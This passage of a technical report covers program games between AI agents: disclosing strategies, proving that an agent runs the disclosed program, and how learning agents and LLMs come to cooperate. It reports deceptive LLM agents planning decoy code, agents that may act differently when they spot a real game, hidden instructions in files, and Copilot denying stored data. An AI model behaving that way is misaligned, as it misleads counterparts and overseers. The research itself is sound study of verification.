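Country 2 wouldn't need a conditional device if it could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. A strong Country 2 would do so, Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness, and the two would make peace. In this model, Country 1 would offer exactly 0.7, so a strong Country 2 would be only just willing to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when players can reveal any part of their type and make binding commitments, incentive compatibility applies only to the information that stays hidden after this unravelling.

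The hidden part can still lead to conflict. In another of their examples, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and they are stronger the higher they camp. If the attackers don't know where the camp is, they aim for the average of the possible locations. Warriors camped low prefer this, because it draws the attackers away from the village. Those with a strength below about 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, keep their position secret, although they could reveal as much or as little as they liked, and the two sides fight. When the warriors' strength is between about 0.18 and 0.38, a peaceful split would have been better for the attackers and no worse for the village.

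Partial proof can also mislead a buyer. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) imagine a buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and expects a forklift, but receives an elephant. For the seller, proving even one property may reveal too much. Proof that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped the Manhattan Project's rivals, even without an explanation of how to produce one.

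A player can sometimes do well just by choosing which facts to prove. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) compares a sender who can disclose verifiable facts with one who can also commit in advance to a disclosure rule. Commitment never hurts the sender, but the paper identifies conditions under which the sender does just as well without it.

Players can also take turns revealing information. In *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), they do this gradually through actions that lower their own payoffs, and each later disclosure compensates the other player for earlier losses. The exchange has to be open-ended, since nobody would accept a loss to make a final disclosure that earned nothing in return.

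### Looking without remembering

Country 2 could also safely admit inspectors who would forget the weak point afterwards. Software might be able to forget on demand, although people can't. Schlegel and Sun (2025) model this in *Conditional Recall* by letting a player erase chosen information with an extra move that the other players can see. They point out that the classic unravelling results assume nobody can take a disclosure back. If disclosure were temporary, a strong Country 2 would have less reason to refuse inspection, so refusing would look more like weakness.

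The main application so far addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. Stephenson and colleagues propose that buyer and seller each send an AI agent into secure hardware, where the seller's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

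Suppose an idea is worth 0.5 with the buyer's investment and 0.1 if the seller develops it alone. Without hardware to protect the idea, the seller keeps it secret and gets 0.1. If the hardware does protect it, the seller discloses it and the agents split the gain of 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.3 and keeps 0.2. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome with this protection, provided the idea isn't valuable enough to make breaking into the hardware worthwhile. For more valuable ideas, the seller discloses only as much as the hardware can protect.

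The buyer still gains on average when its agent makes pricing errors, as long as they stay below 0.4 on the paper's scale, or below 0.6 if the buyer caps what the agent can spend. These limits apply when the seller's share is 60%, as it is here.

Language models don't yet use this kind of protection reliably. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play a seller's agent answering a buyer's questions about an invention. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten, rated how much each model disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when it included a claim that the setting was secure. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

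A passed check had a small effect overall, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. The experiment used no secure hardware and the check results were fake, so a model that distrusted a pass was right, though it couldn't have known that. Bottazzi and Park had also tried protected negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, expecting more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

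The models' caution is reasonable when nobody can be sure that an agent has forgotten. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) explains that deployed agents typically delete information from only one layer, such as a memory file, while traces remain in compressed memory or in the model's stored computations. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial agents, found personal details that no longer appeared in the memory users could see. When asked directly, Microsoft's Copilot denied having stored a user's date of birth, but revealed it in response to an adversarial prompt.

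## Can an agent prove that it will run the strategy it disclosed?

In a program game, the program a player submits is the one that plays. CliqueBot, FairBot and the conditional disclosure devices all rely on this rule, but nothing automatically enforces it when two companies' agents meet. Player 1 could publish CliqueBot but run a program that always defects. If Player 2's CliqueBot checked only the published text, it would cooperate, so Player 1 would get 3 and Player 2 would get −1.

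Before relying on a disclosed program, Player 2 needs to know four things:

- The file is authentic, meaning that it is the complete file Player 1 has put on record and not a doctored copy.
- The program in the file will choose Player 1's action.
- Player 1 can't replace the program between the inspection and the action.
- Player 2 can tell from the file what the program will do.

A gap in any of these lets Player 1 defect unnoticed. Player 2 will expect this and defect too, so publishing the program achieves no more than saying "I will cooperate".

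However, Player 2 doesn't need certainty. Suppose a check catches a swapped program with probability *d*, and both players get 0 when it does. Swapping earns Player 1 an average of 3(1 − *d*), compared with 2 for cooperating, so Player 1 gains nothing by swapping if *d* is at least 1/3. But the check has to happen before the action takes effect, or lead to a penalty, because catching Player 1 afterwards doesn't undo Player 2's loss.

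### Hashes and smart contracts

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If Player 1 publishes the hash of its strategy file in advance, Player 2 can confirm that the file it later receives is the same one, but Player 1 can still run a different strategy.

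A related tool, the commitment scheme, fixes a choice without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a game in which Player 1 seals one of two options, Player 2 guesses which, and Player 1 then opens the envelope or destroys it. Destroying it counts as a loss, so Player 1 can't escape a bad result that way. The game needs this rule because cryptography alone can't force anyone to open an envelope. A program game would need a similar rule, such as treating a player who never produces the promised program as a defector.

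A smart contract can supply rules like this. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and no single party can alter the program unless its code allows that. When a game is only about money, the contract can carry out the whole strategy. For example, the two charitable funds from the start each value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on their own streets at 3. A contract could send two dollars to a climate charity if each fund deposits one, and otherwise return any deposit. Each fund would then get 4 instead of 3 without needing to trust the other.

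*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* uses a similar arrangement that doesn't require agents to disclose their strategies. Agents propose their next actions, and the environment carries out the proposals only if every agent accepts them. This works when the environment controls the actions. A smart contract controls only what is on its blockchain, so it can't make a factory cut production.

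It would also be impractical for every computer on a blockchain to run a large language model. The contract can instead check a short proof of what a model did elsewhere. CoinGeek's *nChain announces first implementation of Verifiable AI on Bitcoin* (2024), a company press release, describes a small demonstration in which a small payment was released by a proof that a neural network had classified an image of a handwritten digit.

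### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement that includes a hash of the program it has loaded, and Player 2 can check that this hash matches the hash of the disclosed program. If it matches, the enclave holds the only key that can sign Player 1's moves, and the game rejects unsigned moves, then the disclosed program is the one choosing Player 1's moves.

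Attestation adds little overhead, but the players have to trust the hardware. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this means trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Player 1 may also have physical access to the machine.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among enclaves from different providers, so that at least *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose there is a probability *p* of detecting each provider's breach, independently of the others, and each colluder pays a penalty *C* if anyone detects a breach. Stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

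*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.5, a single provider can protect a secret worth *C*, while three can protect one worth 21*C*. A flaw shared by all the chips would undermine this calculation. The players could protect a commitment similarly, by requiring several enclaves to sign each move.

Companies already use or offer this technology to reassure customers and auditors. Anthropic describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. Tinfoil (2026) offers a "clean room" in which an auditor supplies a test, an AI company supplies its model, and both get proof of what ran. Public examples of rival AI agents relying on such proofs are hard to find. The closest match is the NDAI agreements that Stephenson and colleagues proposed in 2025, but their paper is a theoretical model. The follow-up experiment by Bottazzi and Park only told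 language models that they were in an enclave.

Rivals who don't trust each other's chips could keep hashed records and re-run computations on separate machines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system, which needs guards and inspections to ensure the equipment is wired correctly.

### Proving what a model produced

Cryptography can also show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without anyone having to trust a chip. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, states the claim as

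*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *W* is the set of model weights fixed by a public commitment, *x* is the prompt, *r* is a random seed that the server didn't choose, and *y* is the reply. A zero-knowledge proof establishes such a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, such as the weights.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, does hide the weights. These are the figures for the two systems, with FlashProve's performance as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026):

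| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |

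(A token is a word or part of a word.) The relative times use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token request, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. That is affordable for a large contract but not for thousands of small trades. Progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model used to test FlashProve. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would prove the same number in about nine seconds.

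Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and how the server groups requests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. Two players could avoid this mismatch by disclosing and running the whole-number version.

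A proof may also cover less than a whole decision. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, and Solberg notes that a reply cut short still passes as a complete one. Song's system works with ordinary floating-point models by checking random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Those settings are good enough to catch a company that serves a cheaper model than it advertises, but they could miss a changed decision, because an agent's choice between cooperating and defecting may be a single token.

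### When the owner changes the prompt

Suppose Player 1 discloses an openly available model and a prompt that tells it to cooperate if the other agent has the same model and prompt, and to defect otherwise. Player 2 inspects both and submits an identical agent. Player 1's owner then adds the line "Today, defect whatever you find" to the prompt. Such a change is plausible, since *VeriLLM* (2025) lists altering prompts for commercial reasons as a common practice among companies that run models for others.

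The hash of the weights still matches, because the weights haven't changed. If the proof allowed the owner to supply any prompt, a proof that these weights produced the word "defect" would also be valid. The proof therefore has to include the disclosed prompt, which is *x* in Solberg's formula. Player 2 can check the proof against the prompt it inspected, and a reply to the altered prompt will fail this check unless the original prompt would have produced the same reply.

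Player 2 has the weights in this case, so it could use a check that takes much less computation. *TOPLOC* stores a compact record of a model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and someone with the model can compare that record with their own run. In tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the owner wants to keep something secret.

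But Player 1's owner could still send "defect" without a proof. To prevent this, the players need something that controls the moves, such as a smart contract that holds both moves until valid proofs arrive and gives both players 0 if either proof is missing. Player 1 then gets 0 if its owner changes the prompt to make the agent defect, and 2 if the owner leaves the prompt alone. An enclave can prevent the problem before the agent acts, as long as the attested hash covers both the prompt and the model and the game accepts only moves that the enclave has signed.

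If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the owner may not need to change the prompt to get a more profitable result. Suppose the disclosed agent defects 5% of the time. An owner who could run it 20 times would get at least one defection 64% of the time, and could submit the most profitable result with a valid proof. This is why Solberg requires a random seed that the server didn't choose. Song's system explicitly doesn't protect against an owner who searches for a favourable seed.

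An owner can also cheat through the agent's tools or memory. Song's proof covers what a tool returned to the model, but not whether it was true. If Player 1's owner controls the tool that looks up Player 2's prompt, the tool can return a false prompt, and the agent will then defect while following its disclosed rule exactly. An enclave can't detect this either. Each agent therefore needs to get the other's file from a source that both players can verify, and the commitment must also cover the agent's memory.

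### Authentic weights that nobody can read

Even then, Player 2 may not know what the agent will do. CliqueBot's rule fits in a sentence, but the model used to test FlashProve consists of 400 billion numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that such weights have no readable structure and that different sets of them can represent the same behaviour. Feeding one network's weights into another would take a huge amount of computation, and it isn't clear how the second network should interpret them.

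The paper also notes that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. That limit doesn't strictly apply to a model whose input and output lengths are capped, because such a model always stops, so someone could in principle test every input. But this is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs of just ten tokens. The paper proposes that agents instead submit readable source code, which language models then interpret.

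An agent's prompt is readable and influences the model's behavior, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model told to cooperate with its copies may misread the other agent's file or follow an instruction hidden in it.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change what a model does by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. Such patterns could give Player 2 useful evidence, for instance that the agent represents its partner as someone to deceive. But finding one mechanism that leads to cooperation doesn't rule out another that leads to defection on an input nobody has examined. Player 2 would need a guarantee covering every input the agent might meet in the real game, and current interpretability methods can't provide one for large language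 models.

### Testing the agent instead

Player 2 can also test the agent as a black box. If the agent cooperates in 300 trial games drawn in the same way as the real one, Player 2 can be 95% confident that it defects less than 1% of the time. Player 2 needs far less certainty than this in the Dilemma. If the agent defects with probability *w* when Player 2 cooperates, Player 2's expected payoff from cooperating is 2 − 3*w*, which is better than mutual defection as long as *w* is below two thirds.

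The calculation fails if the agent can tell the real game from a trial, because it could then deviate without the trials revealing it. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would proof that the tests were genuine. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes how to link test results to a hash of the model's weights, so that a customer can later confirm that the tested model produced an output. This doesn't show that the model will behave as it did in the tests when it recognises that a situation is real.

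The games therefore have to look alike to the agent, not just to the tester. An enclave could run ten games before picking one at random to count, and cancel that game if the agent defected in any of the others. An agent that defected in one game would have a 10% chance of getting 3 and would otherwise get 0, for an average of 0.3, compared with 2 for cooperating throughout. All ten games would need equally convincing messages, account balances and market prices, and the agent must not be able to check any of them against the outside world.

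## Do learning agents find the cooperative equilibria?

If both players submit DupocBot, neither gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, but this doesn't explain how they would come to submit it. A theorist can write a cooperative program and check that it works, but an agent that learns from its own payoffs has to find one by trial and error, usually while the other agent is learning too. For instance, the neural networks that saw only a similarity score learned to cooperate only after initial training that rewarded them for doing well with copies of themselves.

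### Guessing a strategy from past moves

Most learning agents never see each other's code. They watch what the other agent does and try to infer its strategy, which may change while they are learning it.

Suppose an opponent cooperates for 50 rounds, learns that defecting earns it a higher score, and defects for the next 50. An agent that averages over all 100 rounds will expect the opponent to cooperate half the time, even though it now always defects. Looking only at the last ten rounds would fix this, but ten rounds are a small sample. An opponent that cooperates at random half the time has about a 17% chance of cooperating in at least seven of ten rounds, so the agent could think it more cooperative than it is.

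*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* calls this problem policy drift and describes a second one. The agents are estimating each other's strategies at the same time, so each would need a model of what the other believes about it, then a model of what the other believes about that model, and so on.

Reading the opponent's strategy directly avoids the guesswork, because the code contains the rule the opponent is using now, including its responses to situations that haven't come up yet. But neural networks can't easily read each other's weights, so researchers have mostly studied strategies that consist of a few numbers or a short Python program.

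An earlier approach was to predict how the opponent would learn. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in whatever way would raise its payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced opponent-learning awareness, in which a learner also accounts for how its change will affect the opponent's next learning step. Two such learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners defected.

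Adrian Hutter combined this method with transparency in 2020. Each of his agents could predict how the other would play against it. To keep the predictions from looping forever, each agent sometimes acted without predicting, as the ε-grounded program does. The agents reliably learned to cooperate in a one-round Dilemma when they also anticipated each other's learning. They did much worse in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Each agent tried to push the other into giving way, and sometimes neither did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, cite Hutter's study as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperative equilibria, but this leaves out the cooperation he found in the one-round Dilemma.

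### Learning when the numbers are visible

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a model simple enough to show when selfish learning leads to cooperation. Each player's program is a single number, *x* for Player 1 and *y* for Player 2. A higher number makes a player more cooperative, but each player also responds to the other's number. Player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and Player 2 with probability *q*, where

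*p* = σ(*x* + γ*y*) and *q* = σ(*y* + γ*x*)

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, the players act as if they couldn't see each other's numbers. If γ is 0.5 and the players choose *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, Player 1 cooperates 73% of the time and Player 2 cooperates 62% of the time.

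Each player learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving its number a small step in whichever direction raises its own payoff. In this report's Dilemma, Player 1's payoff is 3*q* − *p*, which determines the direction Player 1 moves.

1. Player 1 raises *x* by a tiny amount *h*.
2. Its own probability of cooperating rises by *h* × *p*(1 − *p*), because *p*(1 − *p*) is the slope of σ at that point.
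3. Player 2's probability of cooperating rises by γ*h* × *q*(1 − *q*).
4. Player 1's payoff changes by *h* × [3γ*q*(1 − *q*) − *p*(1 − *p*)].

If both players start at 0, *p* and *q* are both one half, and the change in payoff is *h*(3γ − 1)/4. This is positive when γ is above 1/3, so players learn to cooperate when the coupling is stronger than that and to defect when it is weaker, although they care only about their own payoffs.

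The threshold of 1/3 is the amount a player gives up by cooperating, 1, divided by the amount the other player gains, 3. The lowest discount factor at which permanent retaliation sustains cooperation is also 1/3, because in both cases a player gives up 1 to influence whether it receives 3.

Todorov and colleagues prove a general formula for symmetric games with two players and two actions:

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S)

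R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from exploiting the other player and S from being exploited. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive. With this report's payoffs, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 6, which again gives 1/3. The Dilemma in the paper has R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, so its threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

The researchers also simulated the learning in four games. For each game, they tried 100 values of γ, each with 20 random starting points near 0. The switch from defection to cooperation happened close to the predicted threshold every time.

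### Cooperation that learners reach but shouldn't keep

Learners in this model can settle on cooperation that isn't an equilibrium. Each player's number must stay between −5 and 5. With γ = 0.5 and this report's payoffs, two players whose numbers start at 0 both end up at 5, where they nearly always cooperate and each gets almost 2. But if Player 1 switched to −5, it would get about 2.70, because it would cooperate only 8% of the time while Player 2 still cooperated 92% of the time.

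Gradient ascent misses this opportunity because it takes only small steps, and a small step down from 5 slightly lowers the payoff. A learner that tried larger changes would find the better strategy, and cooperation would break down. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when γ reaches about 0.84. Todorov and colleagues found the same problem in their own Dilemma at γ = 0.7, where a player could gain about 1 by moving away from full cooperation.

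The other weakness is that the model forces each player to respond to the number the other chooses. In a program game, a player can submit "always defect", which ignores the other program. The learners in this model don't have to discover conditional cooperation, because it is already built in.

Todorov and colleagues tested what happens when players also learn how to respond. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that had one adjustable weight on a player's own number and another on the opponent's. The ratio of the second weight to the first corresponds to γ. Players reached high payoffs in all four games when this ratio started at 1.5, but didn't reliably learn to cooperate when both weights started at 0.

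This is probably because a player's weights directly affect only its own action. Becoming more responsive doesn't help a player until the other learns to take advantage of it by cooperating more. In the meantime, any change that makes the player cooperate more lowers its payoff. Even the success from a ratio of 1.5 may be partly due to timing. The learning rate for the weights was a twentieth of the rate for the players' numbers, so the players may have settled on cooperation before the weights had changed much.

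### Learning to make and accept proposals

Learners have an easier task when the environment can enforce agreements. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, the environment carries out the agents' proposals if they all accept them. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action separately.

Suppose both players in the Dilemma propose cooperation and accept the plan only if the other has proposed cooperation too. Each then gets 2. If Player 1 proposes defection instead, Player 2 rejects the plan, both defect and each gets 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a player who rejects any plan in which only one of them cooperates loses nothing by proposing cooperation to a defector.

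Each agent learns what to propose, when to accept and what to do if there is no agreement, and updates all three to raise its own long-term payoff. When it adjusts its proposals, it calculates how they would change the chance that the others accept. An agent that treated the others as a fixed part of its surroundings would miss this effect.

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation nearly every time. When there was no agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to 0, which is clear evidence that they cooperated because of the commitment. Agents that learned independently with no way to commit ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

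The experiment also compared agents that could see each other's strategies during training with agents that had to estimate them. Both groups learned to cooperate, at least in this game, but the second group's behaviour swung more widely before settling down.

The method also worked in some harder games. In one, two players started at opposite ends of a row of squares. Each step a player took towards the other end earned them 1 point and lost the other player 2 points. The agents learned to stay put, which they didn't do under any of the other methods. In another game, a player who exploited the other gained 2 points and the exploited player lost 1, while every other outcome gave both players zero. No one-round agreement could help both players, so the researchers let them commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns exploiting each other, which earned each of them an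 average of 0.5 points per round.

In public goods games with up to ten players, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. But they had help during training from a penalty on proposals that would leave any player worse off than acting separately. Although each agent could still reject a bad deal, the penalty steered it towards proposals that others would like, which self-interest alone might not have done.

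### What language models write without seeing the code

Language models have a head start on these learners because they can already read and write programs. Their training data also includes a lot of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may have taught them to cooperate regardless of the opponent's code. So before attributing their cooperation to disclosure, we need to know how often they cooperate without it.

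In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a Dilemma repeated for 1,000 rounds. They prompted the model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and it described a strategy in English. GPT-4o then turned each description into Python. The programs had access to the history of the game but not to the opponent's code.

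Programs written under neutral instructions behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Most started by cooperating and then followed something like tit-for-tat. Neutral programs written by GPT-4o cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds without reading any code, and those written by Claude did about as well.

The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 3.00 per round against each other. Against an aggressive program, a cooperative program averaged 1.55 and its opponent 2.09. The cooperative programs still cooperated in 37% of those rounds, partly because a program that sees only the history can't detect an exploiter until it has been exploited. A program that read its opponent's code could detect one before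 the first move.

Willis and colleagues then let the strategies compete in populations of 12. At each step, a copy of one player replaced another, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. The process ended when all 12 had the same attitude. When aggressive players started as a third of the population, they would take over in a third of runs if attitude made no difference. With the simplest prompt, they took over in 14% of GPT-4o runs and 4% of Claude runs.

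However, the outcome depended heavily on the starting mix of players. When two thirds of them were aggressive, the aggressive players took over in 66% of runs with GPT-4o and 36% with Claude. Among GPT-4o's programs, an aggressive one averaged 1.81 against aggressive opponents, while a cooperative one averaged 1.55, so a few cooperative players couldn't easily get established.

Aggressive programs also benefited in most cases from accidents, which were added to some games by giving every action a 10% chance of being reversed. With the simplest prompt, accidents lowered the average score of Claude's cooperative programs against each other from 2.99 to 2.07. When Claude had criticised and rewritten its strategies beforehand, accidents raised the share of runs that ended in an aggressive takeover from 16% to 37%. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidents help aggressive players because an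 opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar design with 9,216 programs, half with instructions to be selfish and half with instructions to benefit the group. These programs also respond only to the history of the game. Experiments like these can show how a model tends to play, but not how it would play if it could read its opponent's code.

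### Can language models predict what a program will do?

An agent can't benefit from an opponent's code unless it can work out what the code does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can do this, using 239 Python programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs came from a public library and averaged 76 lines. Twelve models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers.

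Names and comments can give a program away, so there were two harder versions of the test. The masked version removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies with meaningless labels. The obfuscated version replaced nearly all the other names as well, including those of variables and functions, but kept the program's logic. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
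|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4 | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
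| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

The first two models reason before answering by default. The other models' scores come from a prompt that told them to think step by step, which made a large difference. When Mistral Small had to answer immediately, it got only 40.2% of the original programs right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The best models did almost as well without the names, so they were evidently following the logic of the code. Some may still have recognised famous strategies from their structure, since the library is public. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict.

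The question is also narrower than the one a player faces in a program game. An unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat both cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, so the right answer is "yes" for both. But a player deciding whether it can defect without retaliation needs to tell them apart. It also needs to predict how the other program will respond to its own, which the test doesn't cover.

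An accuracy of 88% leaves the reader open to exploitation, because opponents choose their own code and can look for a program among the 12% that the reader gets wrong. That accuracy would be good enough if opponents were chosen at random. In this report's Dilemma, a player that cooperates with an opponent that is 88% likely to cooperate back expects 3 × 0.88 − 1 = 1.64, well above the 0 from mutual defection.

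A model that could prove what a program will do would be harder to fool. Duclaux and colleagues needed to prove how each of their eight programs plays against every other. They wrote some proofs by hand, generated others with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, and checked them all with Lean. So recent models can help with proofs about small programs designed for analysis, but most real software is much harder to reason about.

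The twelve models in the prediction test date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models would probably predict these programs better, but they could probably also write ones that are harder to predict.

### Programs that can read their opponents

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each run had ten matches, and the agents rewrote their programs before every match. When rewriting, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. During a match, each program received the text of the opponent's current program.

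There were three kinds of agent. Payoff maximisers had instructions to get the highest score they could. Cooperative agents had instructions to do this as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving anyone, and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents could mislead their opponents whenever it helped, including in how they wrote their code.

The agents played two games, a ten-round Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means collecting only coins of your own colour.

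All three kinds of agent generally earned the most when they played against a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents somewhat, but the losses were moderate. Deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents, despite their instructions. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the Dilemma depended more on the pairing.

To see how the agents adapted, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each new program with the opponent's previous one. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the new programs unrelated to the opponent's. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and payoff maximisers did some of both. These labels depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and it could also see the agents' private descriptions of their strategies.

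A separate measure tracked whether programs used the opponent's code during play. This use was highest in the first match and then dropped sharply. In the Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents gave up analysing code and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the programs generally became more complex.

So these agents did respond to their opponents' code, but increasingly while writing their programs rather than when the programs ran. A program based on the opponent's last submission can't respond to a change until the next match, whereas CliqueBot and DupocBot can respond during the current one.

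In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent read its opponent's last program and noticed that the opponent always followed a simple rule. It then wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best immediate result. The prediction used the rule from the previous match, so it could have been wrong if the opponent had changed its program.

The agent also planned to disguise its strategy with misleading comments and a decoy function that did nothing. Neither appears in the finished program, perhaps because the coding instructions prohibited comments. A careful reader of the program could have seen that it predicted the opponent's moves. This model's plans to deceive therefore don't always result in deceptive code.

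Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to estimate which kinds of agent would spread in a large population. Payoff maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the calculation compares only the average results of three sets of instructions. A true program equilibrium would have to withstand every program a player could submit.

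### Did the code make them cooperate?

The agents in these experiments could always see each other's code, so there is no comparison group without access. Willis and colleagues found that other models wrote cooperative programs without seeing each other's code, and tit-for-tat needs only the history of play. Much of the cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma might therefore have happened without access.

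A smaller experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner has the same problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, much as CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies. Two separately written programs then played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

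This is much less brittle than CliqueBot. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat if the code was hard to interpret. Two programs that followed this advice could have cooperated without learning anything from each other's code. They also played only against programs generated from the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recognised a defector.

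Two changes would make the evidence clearer. One is to compare agents that can see their opponent's code with agents that can't in a single-round game, where there is no history to respond to. The other is to run the same program against two opponents that have made identical moves but have different code. If the program plays differently against them, it must be responding to the code.

### Rewriting a program after reading the opponent's

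*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* presents a training method called Programmatic Iterated Best Response. Two agents, both using OpenAI's o4-mini, take turns reading each other's program and writing the best reply they can. The method tests each new program and plays it against the other agent's program. The model then uses any error messages and a record of the games to improve its program before the other agent takes a turn.

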